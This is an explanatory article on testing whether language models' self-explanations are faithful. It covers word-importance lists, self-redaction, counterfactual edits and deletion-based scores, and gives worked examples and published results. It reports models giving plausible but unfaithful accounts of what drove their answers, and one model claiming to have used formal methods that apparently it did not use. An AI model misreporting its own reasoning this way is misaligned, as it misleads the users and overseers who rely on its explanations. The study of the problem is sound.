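# Testing what language models say drove their answers: reported word importance, redaction and self-generated counterfactual edits

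## What the tests ask of a model and what they check

A self-explanation is a language model's account of its own answer. If a chatbot has classified a film review as positive, researchers can ask it which words decided its answer, or ask it to edit the review so that it would classify it as negative. To test the explanation, they remove those words or use the edited review, ask the original question again, and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

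### One review, three requests

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a one-line film review: "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education." ChatGPT labelled it positive, with a stated confidence of 1.0, and scored each word's importance from −1 to 1. "Entertainment" and "education" got 0.75 each, "offers" and "rare" got 0.5 each, and everything else got zero.

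Scores like these are a form of attribution explanation, which lists or scores the input words that the model reports as important to its answer. Many testers ask only for the list. To check the explanation, a tester would blank out the four words, leaving "that", "combination", "of" and "and". If the four words determined the verdict, a model given only the remaining words has no basis for one and should answer that it cannot tell. If it still answers "positive", that counts against the explanation.

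In a redaction explanation, the model itself blanks out the words it reports as important and returns the redacted review. The tester feeds this copy back unchanged. If the explanation is faithful, the model should again be unable to give a verdict.

A counterfactual explanation is an edited input that the model says would have led it to a different answer. For the review above, changing "Offers" to "Lacks" would be enough. The model made this edit to turn the review negative, so it should now answer "negative", and "cannot tell" counts as a failure here. The edit should also be small, because a completely new review would reveal little about what drove the model's answer to the original.

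In all three cases, the repeat question goes into a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answer or the request to explain it. Otherwise the model might change its answer only to follow instructions given earlier in the conversation.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) shows how the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, responded to all three requests about one film review. The review called a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly "awful" and "the worst", and Llama 2 labelled it negative. When asked for the decisive words, the model named "awful" and "worst", as most readers would, but it still answered "negative" with both words blanked out. When asked to blank out words itself, it covered "Kelly", "America" and "Irish", left "awful" and "worst" visible, and again answered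 "negative". When asked for a positive version with as few edits as possible, it wrote an almost entirely new review that ended by calling the film a must-see, and it labelled that review positive.

The counterfactual passed, but the word list and the redaction failed. Those two also identified different words as important, though they came from the same model and the same review. The word list's failure is understandable, since the rest of the review still contains complaints about the hero's accent and the American look of the setting. But Madsen and colleagues had asked for words without which nobody could determine the sentiment, and the sentiment was still clear without "awful" and "worst".

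The tests share a principle stated by Huang and colleagues. If an explanation picks out part of the input as important, changing that part should markedly change the prediction. Here *f(x)* is the model's answer to an input *x*, and *x′* is the input after the blanking or the edit. A word list or a redaction passes when *f(x′)* differs from *f(x)*, or, in the stricter version, when *f(x′)* is "unknown". A counterfactual passes when *f(x′)* is the label the edit was meant to produce. The pass rate is the share of tested cases in which the answer changes as the explanation implies.

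### Convincing is not the same as faithful

Citing "awful" and "worst" looked like a good explanation, but it failed. Because of cases like this, researchers distinguish plausibility, which is how right an explanation seems to a human reader, from faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what drove the model's answer. An explanation can have either one without the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that much of the field was confusing how convincing an explanation is with how faithful it is, and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. They also warned against judging faithfulness by how much an explanation helps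 its users. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) points to training as a reason to expect language models to be better at plausibility than at faithfulness. Developers train them first on trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) of human writing, then on the judgments of human raters, who reward replies that read as coherent. Neither stage rewards a model for accurately reporting its own workings. In one of the paper's examples, a model labels the sentence "The movie was boring but visually ok" negative and highlights "boring". Any reader would find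 that explanation plausible because of what "boring" means in English, even if the model had relied on something else.

### Why nobody can mark the answers

The tests can't simply compare each explanation with the true one, because nobody has the true one. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they cannot write a set of correct explanations to mark against. People can mark the words they think would justify an answer, but agreement with those marks measures plausibility, not faithfulness. This comparison also fails when an explanation is most useful, which is when the model has made a mistake and we want to know what misled it.

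Asking the model how it arrived at its explanation does not settle the matter either. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) covers three models that were asked to decide whether two database records describe the same thing. When asked for attributions, none ran a formal attribution method. Claude openly described using a rough rule of thumb. ChatGPT-5 said it had used formal methods, a claim nobody could verify. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, named different procedures for different records, including word-embedding similarity, token overlap and lexicographic distance.

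One partial way round the problem is to build a model whose reasons are known. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to particular weights on the attributes of each option, then asked the models what weights they were using. The reported weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 and 0.50. When the same models without that training were asked about the same decisions, their reports correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so informed guessing does not explain the result. This is evidence that models can report on some of what drives them. However, the reports are far from perfect (a correlation of 0.54 accounts for under a third of the variation), and the method works only for preferences that were deliberately trained into the model.

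For an ordinary model with an ordinary answer, behaviour on altered inputs has to stand in for the answer key. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, show how far the substitution goes. They wanted examples of faithful explanations to train on, and none existed. So they blanked out each word of a sentence in turn and measured how far the model's probability for its own answer fell:

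influence of word *w* = *p*(answer | full sentence) − *p*(answer | sentence with *w* blanked)

The word with the largest drop became the "correct" explanation. In "I hate waking up early", that word is "hate", so the matching redaction covers it and the matching counterfactual reads "I love waking up early". Even these constructed explanations often failed. On 1,000 short texts from a sentiment dataset, blanking the most influential word changed the answer of Tulu-2 7B, a small open model, only 34% of the time. Blanking the word the model had named changed it 12% of the time. Some one-word explanations probably fail because no single word decided the answer.

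### Where the tests come from

The removal test is older than chatbots. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used it on heatmaps, pictures that show which parts of a photograph mattered to an image classifier. They replaced small squares of the photograph with random pixels, starting with the squares that the heatmap ranked highest, and tracked how fast the classifier's score fell. If the heatmap is good, the score should fall faster than it does when the squares are replaced in random order. On one collection of photographs, a well-known type of heatmap did worse than random order.

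*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought the idea to text as a shared benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. The benchmark scores agreement with those marks separately from faithfulness, which it measures in two ways. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence in its answer falls when the words said to matter are removed. Sufficiency is how much of that confidence remains when only those words are kept. Both measures require a confidence figure from the model, which many commercial chatbots do not supply.

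Counterfactual explanations of automated decisions have legal origins. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) asked what a company owes a person whom an algorithm has turned down. In their example, the company tells a loan applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. Ideally, such an explanation describes the smallest change to the applicant's situation that would have altered the decision. It should help the applicant understand the decision, contest it, or do something about it.

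In this earlier work, a separate algorithm usually produced the explanation. Researchers began asking the model itself when ChatGPT arrived. In 2023, Huang and colleagues applied the established measures to ChatGPT's word scores and found its confidence figures too coarse for those measures. Their prompts also had to insist on a best guess, because ChatGPT would sometimes refuse to judge a sentence with words missing. A year later, Madsen and colleagues dropped the confidence figures and, instead of insisting on a guess, let the model answer "unknown", which they counted as the sign of a faithful word list or redaction. They also added a test for counterfactuals. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) adapted that test for ten open models, with film reviews as one of its two tasks.

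### Why ask the model at all

Self-explanations can be unreliable, but they are easier to get than explanations from the older algorithms. Many of those algorithms need access to the model's internals, which the makers of closed models do not give out. Others, such as the widely used method LIME, need many queries on altered copies of each input. A self-explanation can come in the same reply as the answer, and testing it takes one more question, so anyone who can use the chatbot can run the test.

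The other reason is that people already ask for these explanations, and not only about films. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note that they appeal in healthcare because an explanation in plain language can help win the trust of clinicians and patients. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation without checking may choose the wrong treatment.

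In an example from Madsen and colleagues, Llama 2 answered "no" when asked whether a biology graduate was a good fit for a senior software engineering job. Asked for an edit of at most five words that would change its answer to "yes", it replaced "Bachelor in Biology" with "BSc in CS". In a fresh session, it answered "yes" for the edited résumé. This gives the applicant evidence, beyond the model's own explanation, that the edit changes the decision. If the edit had instead been to delete "women's" from "women's chess club", the employer would have had evidence of bias against women, a pattern Amazon found in a hiring system in 2018.

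### The answer and the input, not the computation between them

A changed answer shows that the model's output depended on the altered words in that input, but it doesn't show what the model computed along the way. Wachter and colleagues made this distinction deliberately. Their loan statement describes how a decision depends on facts about the applicant, without describing the algorithm's internal logic.

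In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that tests with this limit should not be said to measure faithfulness, because they measure only self-consistency, or whether the model "keeps its story straight". They say a test of the model's inner workings would be more like a lie detector, which picks up signs such as blood pressure that a speaker cannot easily suppress. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) reply that if changing an input changes the output, the tester has learned that the model's reasoning depends on that input in that context. They add that examining a model's internals can mislead, since one prominent method for reading a model's knowledge from them turned out to often pick up unrelated features.

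The reply seems right about word removal but less convincing for edits that the model writes itself. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could pass without any insight into its own workings if it imitates people well both when it labels a text and when it edits one. The Ned Kelly rewrite looks like an example. Almost anyone would call the new review positive, so the model's agreement is little evidence of what made it call the old one negative.

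Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also look only at behaviour, but their standard is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases. They had 18 recent models explain their judgments about heart disease, income, whether an employee would quit and other matters. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, but between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of taking no active measures. When the men and women were exchanged, it swerved.

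## Running a redaction test step by step

To run a redaction test, researchers remove the words a model named as decisive and have it answer again. Madsen and colleagues tested three families of open chat models from 2023 (Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral). The texts were 25,000 film reviews, 1,000 short puzzles about where somebody is, 600 stories with questions, and 277 passages that might or might not imply a given statement.

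### The procedure

For a film review, the test goes as follows.

1. Ask the model to classify the review. The prompt begins "What is the sentiment of the following paragraph?" It then warns that the text "can contain redacted words marked with [REDACTED]" and offers four answers: "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "unknown".
2. Open a new session, paste in the same review and ask for the explanation. For a word list, the request is to "list the most important words for determining the sentiment", with the condition that "without these words the sentiment can not be determined". For a redaction, ask the model to replace those words with [REDACTED] itself, under the same condition.
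3. If the model gave a word list, find each listed word in the review and put [REDACTED] in its place. If it gave a redacted copy, use the copy as it is, minus any preamble such as "Sure!"
4. Open another new session and repeat the prompt from step 1 word for word, with the masked review in place of the original.
5. Score the second answer. "Unknown" passes, and the original label fails.

The wording in step 4 has to match step 1 so that only the review differs. If "unknown" were an option only the second time, adding it could by itself change the answer. In the other tasks, the tester masks only the passage and leaves the question, answer choices or statement intact.

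Every prompt also ends with "Do not explain the answer," because the test can't check extra commentary and generating it takes time. Models often add some anyway, so the tester needs a rule for extracting the label from a longer reply. Madsen and colleagues wrote their prompts using one set of texts and reported results on another, which guards against tuning the wording to the test cases. Their code is public. Its documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces under the title *Interpretability faithfulness and introspection in conversational LLMs*, lists "importance" (the word list) and "redacted" as separate tasks that a tester can run from the command line.

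Madsen and colleagues copied their generation settings from a public chat site so that the models would behave as they do for ordinary users. Those settings allow a little randomness, and the study took one reply per prompt. Herrewijnen and colleagues object to treating single runs as definitive, because a model's answers and explanations can vary between runs on the same input. This is one reason they think word-removal tests suit self-explanations poorly. Repeating the questions deals with much of this objection. If the model answers "negative" five times out of five before the masking and "unknown" all five times after it, chance is unlikely to explain the change.

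The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, also needs checking. Madsen and colleagues ran Falcon with its default system prompt, which describes a model that "will never decline to answer a question". That could discourage a model from answering "unknown", which is the answer that passes the test. The larger Falcon model still redacted film reviews comparatively well, so the effect can't have been overwhelming on that task.

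### Masks, the notice and the "unknown" option

Deleting "awful" from "this movie is awful" leaves a broken sentence. A model might change its answer because the sentence is broken, and the tester would wrongly take the change as evidence for the explanation. Researchers call such an input out of distribution, meaning it is unlike the model's training data. Madsen and colleagues therefore replace the word with [REDACTED], which keeps the sentence's shape and shows where something is missing.

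Masks can be out of distribution too. Madsen's doctoral thesis, *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing* (2024), measured this on RoBERTa, an older model that learned language partly by filling in masked words. After ordinary training on classification tasks, RoBERTa did worse on completely masked text than a rule that always picks the most common label. A model that could handle masks should at least have matched that rule. After Madsen retrained it with random words masked in half of the examples, RoBERTa matched the rule and lost no accuracy on ordinary text.

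Few testers can retrain a chatbot. Madsen suggests that mentioning the masks in the prompt, as the notice in step 1 does, may be enough for a chat model. The evidence for this is weaker. Madsen and colleagues found that leaving out the notice hardly changed the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, but that comparison used intact texts. It shows that the notice does no harm but leaves open whether it helps a model read text with gaps.

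They also argue that masking is safe because word lists and redactions gave similar results, and because a redacted copy that the model wrote itself should be familiar to it. This is not very convincing, since both kinds of masked text could confuse the model in the same way.

The "unknown" option lets a model report that the redaction removed the words it needed to choose a label. Without this option, the model has to guess, and its guess may match the original label by chance. But a prompt that mentions missing words and offers "unknown" may also lead the model to choose "unknown" whenever it sees gaps, regardless of which words are missing. Masking random words as a control shows whether this happens.

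### Which second answers pass

Under the published rule, an explanation is faithful if the model cannot classify the redacted text. An answer of "unknown" therefore passes. The original label and the opposite label both fail, because either one means the model still classified the text.

Failing the explanation in that last case makes sense only if the tester asked for words without which the sentiment could not be determined. Suppose a review reads "I expected a dreadful film, but it was wonderful", and the model names "wonderful". With that word masked, the model may well answer "negative". The explanation then fails because the model could still determine a sentiment, which can look harsh since the word clearly mattered. If the tester asks only for the most important words, a model that names the two strongest out of twenty has done what it was asked, and it shouldn't fail just because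 the other eighteen still reveal the sentiment.

"Neutral" is harder to score, and Madsen and colleagues do not say how they handled it. "Neutral" could mean that the remaining text is balanced, which is a classification, or that the text gives no basis for one, which is the same as "unknown". A tester should decide how to count "neutral" before seeing any results and report how often it came up.

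Other researchers use different pass criteria. Doi and colleagues offer no "unknown" option and pass any explanation that changes the model's answer. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) tests an explanation that accompanies a multiple-choice question. The model names the five words in the explanation that mattered most, and the tester masks them. The model may then answer "insufficient" if the explanation no longer supports "a confident choice". This test is probably easier to pass than Madsen's, since a model can lean towards an answer without being confident of it. But the question stays visible, so a model that knows the answer may not need the explanation.

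### Which steps need a fresh session

The second classification always needs a fresh session. With counterfactuals, the model might otherwise just follow the earlier request. With redactions, an old session could distort the result in either direction. The model could find the masked words in the original review, so a faithful explanation would fail the test. It could also see the earlier request's remark that the sentiment can't be determined without these words, so an unfaithful explanation might pass. Anyone testing through a consumer app should also switch off any memory feature that carries material between conversations.

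It is less clear whether the *explanation* needs its own session. Madsen and colleagues insist only on separating it from the second classification, so separating it from the first is a choice. In their published worked examples, the explanation does get its own session. The model sees the review but not the answer it gave, and the standard prompt asks about "the sentiment", not "your answer".

Asking for the explanation without showing the model its answer has some merit, because a model that can see its answer may just pick words that make "negative" look reasonable. If the answer is hidden, the model has to work out which words would affect it. This is possible in principle because the same network produces both the answer and the explanation.

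When the explanation comes from a separate session, nothing ties it to the answer. If the model said "negative" in the first session but would lean towards "positive" in the second, it will list the words that support "positive". Using low randomness and keeping only the reviews that the model classified correctly both make this rarer. But a list of the words that matter to a review's sentiment doesn't quite explain why the model answered as it did. The setup also differs from normal use, since users usually ask "why?" in the same conversation.

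Doi and colleagues request the explanation right after the answer, as users do. *Mind the Gap* likewise prompted models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to explain their previous output. The explanations largely agreed with human judgment but did not fully reflect the models' decisions, so showing a model its answer does not ensure a faithful explanation. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* offers a compromise, a prompt that tells the model which choice it predicted before asking for the words that led to it.

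The same conversation seems the better choice for checking the explanations that users actually get. A separate session suits the narrower question of whether a model can predict what its own answers depend on. Trying both requires two more questions per input.

### Word list or redacted copy

When the model provides a word list, the experimenter does the masking, so the rest of the text stays unchanged. But the listed words may not match the text exactly. Llama 2 wrote "Awful" where the review had "awful". For a passage about Microsoft's Hotmail service, it listed "rival(s)", which did not match "rivals", so that word stayed visible. The explanation still passed because "Microsoft", "Hotmail" and "250MB" were all masked.

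Matching can also mask too much. One puzzle read "Mary went back to the office. Then, John went back to the bathroom." Asked which words determine where Mary is, Llama 2 named "back" and "office". The test then masked "back" in both sentences, although the second has no bearing on where Mary is. Sensible matching rules would ignore capitalization and punctuation, match only whole words (otherwise "art" would mask part of "party"), and specify in advance whether to mask every occurrence. The tester should also count the listed words that match nothing in the text.

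A redacted copy avoids these problems, because the model's copy shows which occurrence to cover. Madsen and colleagues thought producing one might be the easier task, since language models may have built-in mechanisms for copying text. But a model can alter other words as it copies, or add remarks. On the Mary puzzle, Llama 2 masked "office" and "bathroom", then added that it would be difficult to determine where Mary is without the redacted words. That remark stayed in the text for the second classification.

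Llama 2 still answered "office". The remark didn't cause this, because the model gave the same answer in a variant that used [REMOVED] as the mask and left no remark behind. The redaction is also hard to fault, since nothing left in the text indicates where Mary went. The question still offered "hallway", "office" and "unknown", and the model seems to have guessed. The error is probably in the second classification, but the test counts it against the explanation. The word list for the same puzzle also included "office", and in that test the model answered "unknown" and passed.

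Neither form limits how much the model may redact. A model could pass by redacting the entire review, which would explain nothing about its answer. Madsen and colleagues report that this did not happen in practice. Recording the number of redacted words is still useful, because redacting more words makes passing more likely.

### Which inputs to leave out

Madsen and colleagues drop two kinds of case before they compute a pass rate. The first is replies with no usable content, such as "I'm sorry, but as an AI model I can not do that." A model that refuses to explain has not given an unfaithful explanation. Refusals at the second classification need more care. If the model declines to judge a review because too many words are missing, it has in effect answered "unknown", so dropping the case leaves out a pass.

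They also drop every input that the model initially misclassified, because of a problem with the counterfactual test. Suppose the model calls a positive review negative, and the tester, going by the true label, asks for an edit that makes it negative. The model could pass by returning the review unchanged. This can't happen in a redaction test, because a request for important words doesn't include a target label.

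The exclusion does have other uses there. It removes reviews the model called "unknown" from the start, which would otherwise pass automatically, and it ensures that all three kinds of explanation are tested on the same inputs. But it also removes the model's mistakes, which are the answers people most need explained. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion makes models harder to compare and may unbalance the labels. For a redaction test on its own, it is probably better to keep the mistakes and report them separately.

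### The one-word test

Doi and colleagues removed the advantage of long lists by allowing only one word. The model named the most important word, masked one word, or changed one word so that its answer would change. They used the 7-billion and 13-billion parameter versions of Tulu-2, an open chat model built on Llama 2. The models judged the sentiment of social media posts, decided whether one sentence implied another, and sorted news headlines into four topics, with about 5,000 texts for each task.

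Doi and colleagues exclude cases where the model breaks the instructions, because they don't regard these failures as evidence of unfaithfulness. A word list must contain exactly one word, taken from the text. A redaction must mask one word and leave the rest unchanged. A counterfactual must differ by one word and may not use the label itself, such as "positive".

These are the pass rates before any extra training, with the number of cases that survived the exclusions in parentheses:

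| Model and explanation | Posts | Sentence pairs | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, word list | 12.0% (4,600) | 19.9% (4,925) | 24.8% (4,528) |
| 7B, redaction | 10.2% (886) | 24.4% (1,330) | 23.7% (1,743) |
| 7B, counterfactual | 17.3% (529) | 7.6% (659) | 8.7% (691) |
| 13B, word list | 14.0% (4,618) | 17.7% (4,865) | 18.5% (4,204) |
| 13B, redaction | 11.0% (1,291) | 31.7% (685) | 14.9% (2,743) |
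| 13B, counterfactual | 30.3% (1,072) | 24.3% (536) | 4.9% (1,094) |

No rate reaches a third, but 100% was not achievable. For the smaller model on posts, the ceiling was about 34%, the rate for masking the most influential word, because with only two labels hardly any other single word could have done better.

The missing "unknown" option probably also lowers the rates. A model that defaults to "negative" when the redacted post is unclear will keep its answer on every negative post, even if it correctly identified the word that drove that answer.

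The counts in parentheses matter as much as the percentages. The 13B model produced a valid one-word redaction for only 685 of 4,998 sentence pairs. Its pass rate was higher for redacting (31.7%) than for naming a word (17.7%), but the redaction rate covers only the minority of texts on which the model managed the task, and those may well be the easy ones. Redaction produced roughly 217 passes, against about 861 for the word lists.

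Doi and colleagues also removed the one-word limit for the posts. Word lists then passed more often, at 21.6% for the smaller model and 23.4% for the larger. Redactions passed 7.4% and 12.5% of the time, so allowing more masked words raised their pass rates little, if at all.

### A worked tally

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester runs the word-list form on 200 film reviews.

| Step | Dropped | Left |
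|---|---|---|
| Reviews at the start | – | 200 |
| First classification was wrong | 24 | 176 |
| Model refused or gave no list | 16 | 160 |
| No listed word appears in the review | 10 | 150 |

On the remaining 150 reviews, the model's second answer is "unknown" 54 times, "neutral" 12 times, the opposite label 9 times and the original label 75 times. Under the strict rule, the pass rate is 54 out of 150, or 36%. Other defensible choices give different rates from the same replies:

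| Choice | Passes / cases | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only "unknown" passes | 54 / 150 | 36% |
| "Neutral" passes too | 66 / 150 | 44% |
| Any changed answer passes | 75 / 150 | 50% |
| Only "unknown" passes; the 26 unusable explanations count as failures | 54 / 176 | 31% |
| Only "unknown" passes; all 50 dropped reviews count as failures | 54 / 200 | 27% |

The tester could also keep the 24 misclassified reviews. Suppose 20 of them yield usable lists, and the model answers "unknown" for 14 of those after redaction, perhaps because it was unsure about these reviews to begin with. The strict rate would then rise to 68 out of 170, or 40%.

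With 150 cases, sampling error is about eight percentage points either way. The choice of rule has a larger effect, changing the result from 27% to 50%.

Exclusions can also change how models rank. A second model might get the same 176 reviews right and pass the test on the same 54, but fail to give a usable list for 60 reviews instead of 26. Its pass rate would be 54 out of 116, or 47%, against the first model's 36%, only because more of its reviews were excluded. If the tester publishes the count at every step, readers can see this and recompute the rate under whichever rule they prefer.

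## Scoring each word's importance and deleting words in order

The graded version of a redaction test produces a number instead of a pass or fail. The model scores every word of the text for importance, and the tester deletes words in the order of those scores. After each deletion, the tester asks the question again and records how confident the model is in its original answer. If the scores are faithful, confidence should drop quickly when the highest-scored words are deleted first and slowly when they are deleted last.

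### The five scores

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) collects the formulas that Huang and colleagues later applied to ChatGPT. For a sentence *x* of *L* words, *f(x)* is the model's confidence in the label it gave the full sentence.

comprehensiveness = average of [*f(x)* − *f*(*x* without its top *k* words)], for *k* = 0, 1, …, *L*

sufficiency = average of [*f(x)* − *f*(the top *k* words alone)], for *k* = 0, 1, …, *L*

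High comprehensiveness is good. Sufficiency in this form measures a shortfall, so a low value is good, despite the name.

The other three scores work as follows.

- Decision flip on removing the top word: 1 if deleting the single highest-scored word changes the label, and 0 if it doesn't. The average over many sentences is a flip rate.
- Fraction removed before a flip: the number of words the tester has to delete, from the top down, before the label changes, divided by *L*. It is 1 if the label never changes, and low values are good.
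- Deletion rank correlation: the tester deletes each word on its own, puts it back, and records how far confidence fell. Spearman's rank correlation then compares those falls with the model's scores. It is 1 if the two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

All five depend only on the order of the scores. A model that gives its top two words 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.8.

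### One sentence worked through

Suppose a model labels "A truly great film" positive and scores each word's importance, giving "great" 0.9, "truly" 0.5, "film" 0.1 and "A" 0.

| *k* | Top *k* words deleted | Confidence | Top *k* words alone | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A truly great film | 0.95 | (empty) | 0.50 |
| 1 | A truly film | 0.60 | great | 0.90 |
| 2 | A film | 0.55 | truly great | 0.95 |
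| 3 | A | 0.50 | truly great film | 0.95 |
| 4 | (empty) | 0.50 | A truly great film | 0.95 |

For comprehensiveness, the falls from 0.95 are 0, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.45, which average 0.33. For sufficiency, the shortfalls are 0.45, 0.05, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.10. The top-word flip is 0 because the model still classifies "A truly film" as positive, at 0.60.

Deleting the words in reverse order would give a comprehensiveness of 0.10 and a sufficiency of 0.33. The two numbers swap because deleting the lowest-ranked words first leaves the highest-ranked words in place, as the sufficiency test does.

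Every order ends with an empty sentence, so even a random order scores above zero on comprehensiveness. Zhou and Shah measured this baseline on a version of RoBERTa trained to judge film-review sentences. Random orders averaged 0.22 for comprehensiveness and 0.21 for sufficiency. LIME's orders scored 0.68 and 0.03, and the best orders found by direct search scored 0.74 and 0.02. Deleting the top-ranked word flipped 3% of decisions under a random order and 26% under LIME's. On this model, the scores clearly separated good orders from bad ones.

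### ChatGPT's word scores

Huang and colleagues ran the first such study of a chatbot's own explanations. They drew 100 sentences at random from the same collection of film reviews and had ChatGPT label each one, state its confidence between 0 and 1, and score every word and punctuation mark. One prompt asked for the scores before the label, and another asked for the label first. Two other prompts asked only for the most important words instead of scores, about one for every five words in the sentence. The researchers added these because they had to demand a rigid programming format to get consistent scores, and they worried that this unnatural request might make the scores less faithful.

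After each deletion, they ran the shortened sentence through the whole original prompt again and ignored the new word scores, because they considered a model with a different prompt to be in effect a different model. The results for the two orders are therefore not strictly comparable, since each describes a different "model".

They also computed two standard explanations for comparison. LIME deletes random groups of words and fits a simple formula to the results. Occlusion scores each word by how much confidence falls when only that word is deleted.

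| Prompt and explanation | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Top-word flips (high is good) | Fraction before flip (low is good) | Rank correlation (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first: ChatGPT's own | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Scores first: LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Scores first: occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% | 0.57 | 0.00 |
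| Label first: ChatGPT's own | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| Label first: LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Label first: occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% | 0.64 | −0.02 |

Deleting the word ChatGPT scored as most important changed 16% of its decisions when it scored the words before labelling, and 7% when it labelled first. No method was consistently best. Huang and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's own scores performed about as well as LIME's and could be a substitute that takes less computation, since LIME took about 20 minutes and an average of 183 altered sentences per explanation.

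"On a par" means less than it seems to, because the comparison doesn't include deleting words in random order. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of a comprehensiveness of 0.19 came from choosing the right words and how much came from deleting any words at all. With 100 sentences, the gap between 16% and 18% is also only two sentences.

Asking only for the top words, rather than a score for every word, made little difference. Deleting all the named words at once flipped 34% of decisions when the words came before the label and 31% when the label came first. Deleting the same number of top-ranked words from the full scores flipped 32% and 29%, respectively.

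Requesting an explanation also made ChatGPT worse at the task. It labelled 92% of the sentences correctly when it gave only a label and a confidence. Accuracy fell to 85% when it scored the words before labelling and 88% when it scored them afterwards. With the top-words prompts, the figures were 80% and 83%, respectively. Each difference amounts to a few sentences, but accuracy fell in all four cases. A tester who asks for the answer and the explanation together may therefore get an explanation of a somewhat different answer from the one an ordinary user would get.

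### Why the scores discriminated poorly

The sentences averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used only 2.72 different scores per sentence when it scored first and 5.69 when it labelled first. In "Ford deserves to be remembered at Oscar time for crafting this wonderful portrait", for example, it gave "Ford", "deserves", "remembered" and "crafting" 0.5 each. Huang and colleagues deleted tied words in random order, so when ChatGPT scored first, chance determined most of the deletion order.

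They tried to fix this by showing ChatGPT examples with finer scores, such as 0.825 for "great". ChatGPT copied the numbers. It gave "great" 0.825 in a new sentence too, and gave most of the remaining words the same score, 0.033. This was worse than rounding, because the scores now reflected the examples in the prompt.

The confidence figures were just as coarse, nearly always round numbers such as 0.50, 0.80 or 0.90. The researchers used the figures that ChatGPT wrote in its replies because OpenAI did not give them access to the probabilities that the model assigns to its next token.

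It isn't clear what the numbers meant. The prompt asked ChatGPT for its confidence in the label it chose, which should be high for an obviously bad review. But ChatGPT gave 0.00 to a sentence calling a film "a hideous, confusing spectacle", as if it were rating how positive the review was. It gave another critical sentence 0.70, which fits confidence in the label better. The published formula for flips with the top-words prompts counts anything above 0.5 as positive, so mixing the two scales would have distorted the results.

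Deleting a single word left ChatGPT's figure exactly unchanged for 82.6% of words when it scored the words first and for 54.5% when it labelled the text first. In one example, the researchers deleted words one at a time from "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever." After four deletions, only "One of the , movies ." remained, and ChatGPT's figure was still 0.80. Deleting "One" then lowered it to 0.50. Huang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT fills in missing words as if they were typing errors, much as a person would. Redundancy between words could have the same effect.

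The rank correlations show how badly this damaged the test. Occlusion should score 1 on that measure, because it ranks words by the same quantity that the measure compares them with. On ChatGPT it scored 0.00 and −0.02. Huang and colleagues blame ties, which they again broke at random. Ties can't be the whole explanation, because words whose deletion mattered should still have ranked above the rest, and they made up nearly half of all words when the label came first. Something else probably contributed, perhaps variation in ChatGPT's replies between runs. Whatever the cause, a measure that scores occlusion near 0 when it should score 1 can't be used to judge the other explanations.

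Huang and colleagues similarly argued that a person couldn't put a precise number on the effect of losing one word in twenty either, and that researchers may need different tests for models that reason in a more human way.

### Masking a fifth of the text at a time

A coarser test avoids some of these problems. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) asked models for important phrases instead of word scores, masked a fifth of the text at each step, and tracked the model's label instead of its stated confidence. It tested three small open models: Google's Gemma with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion.

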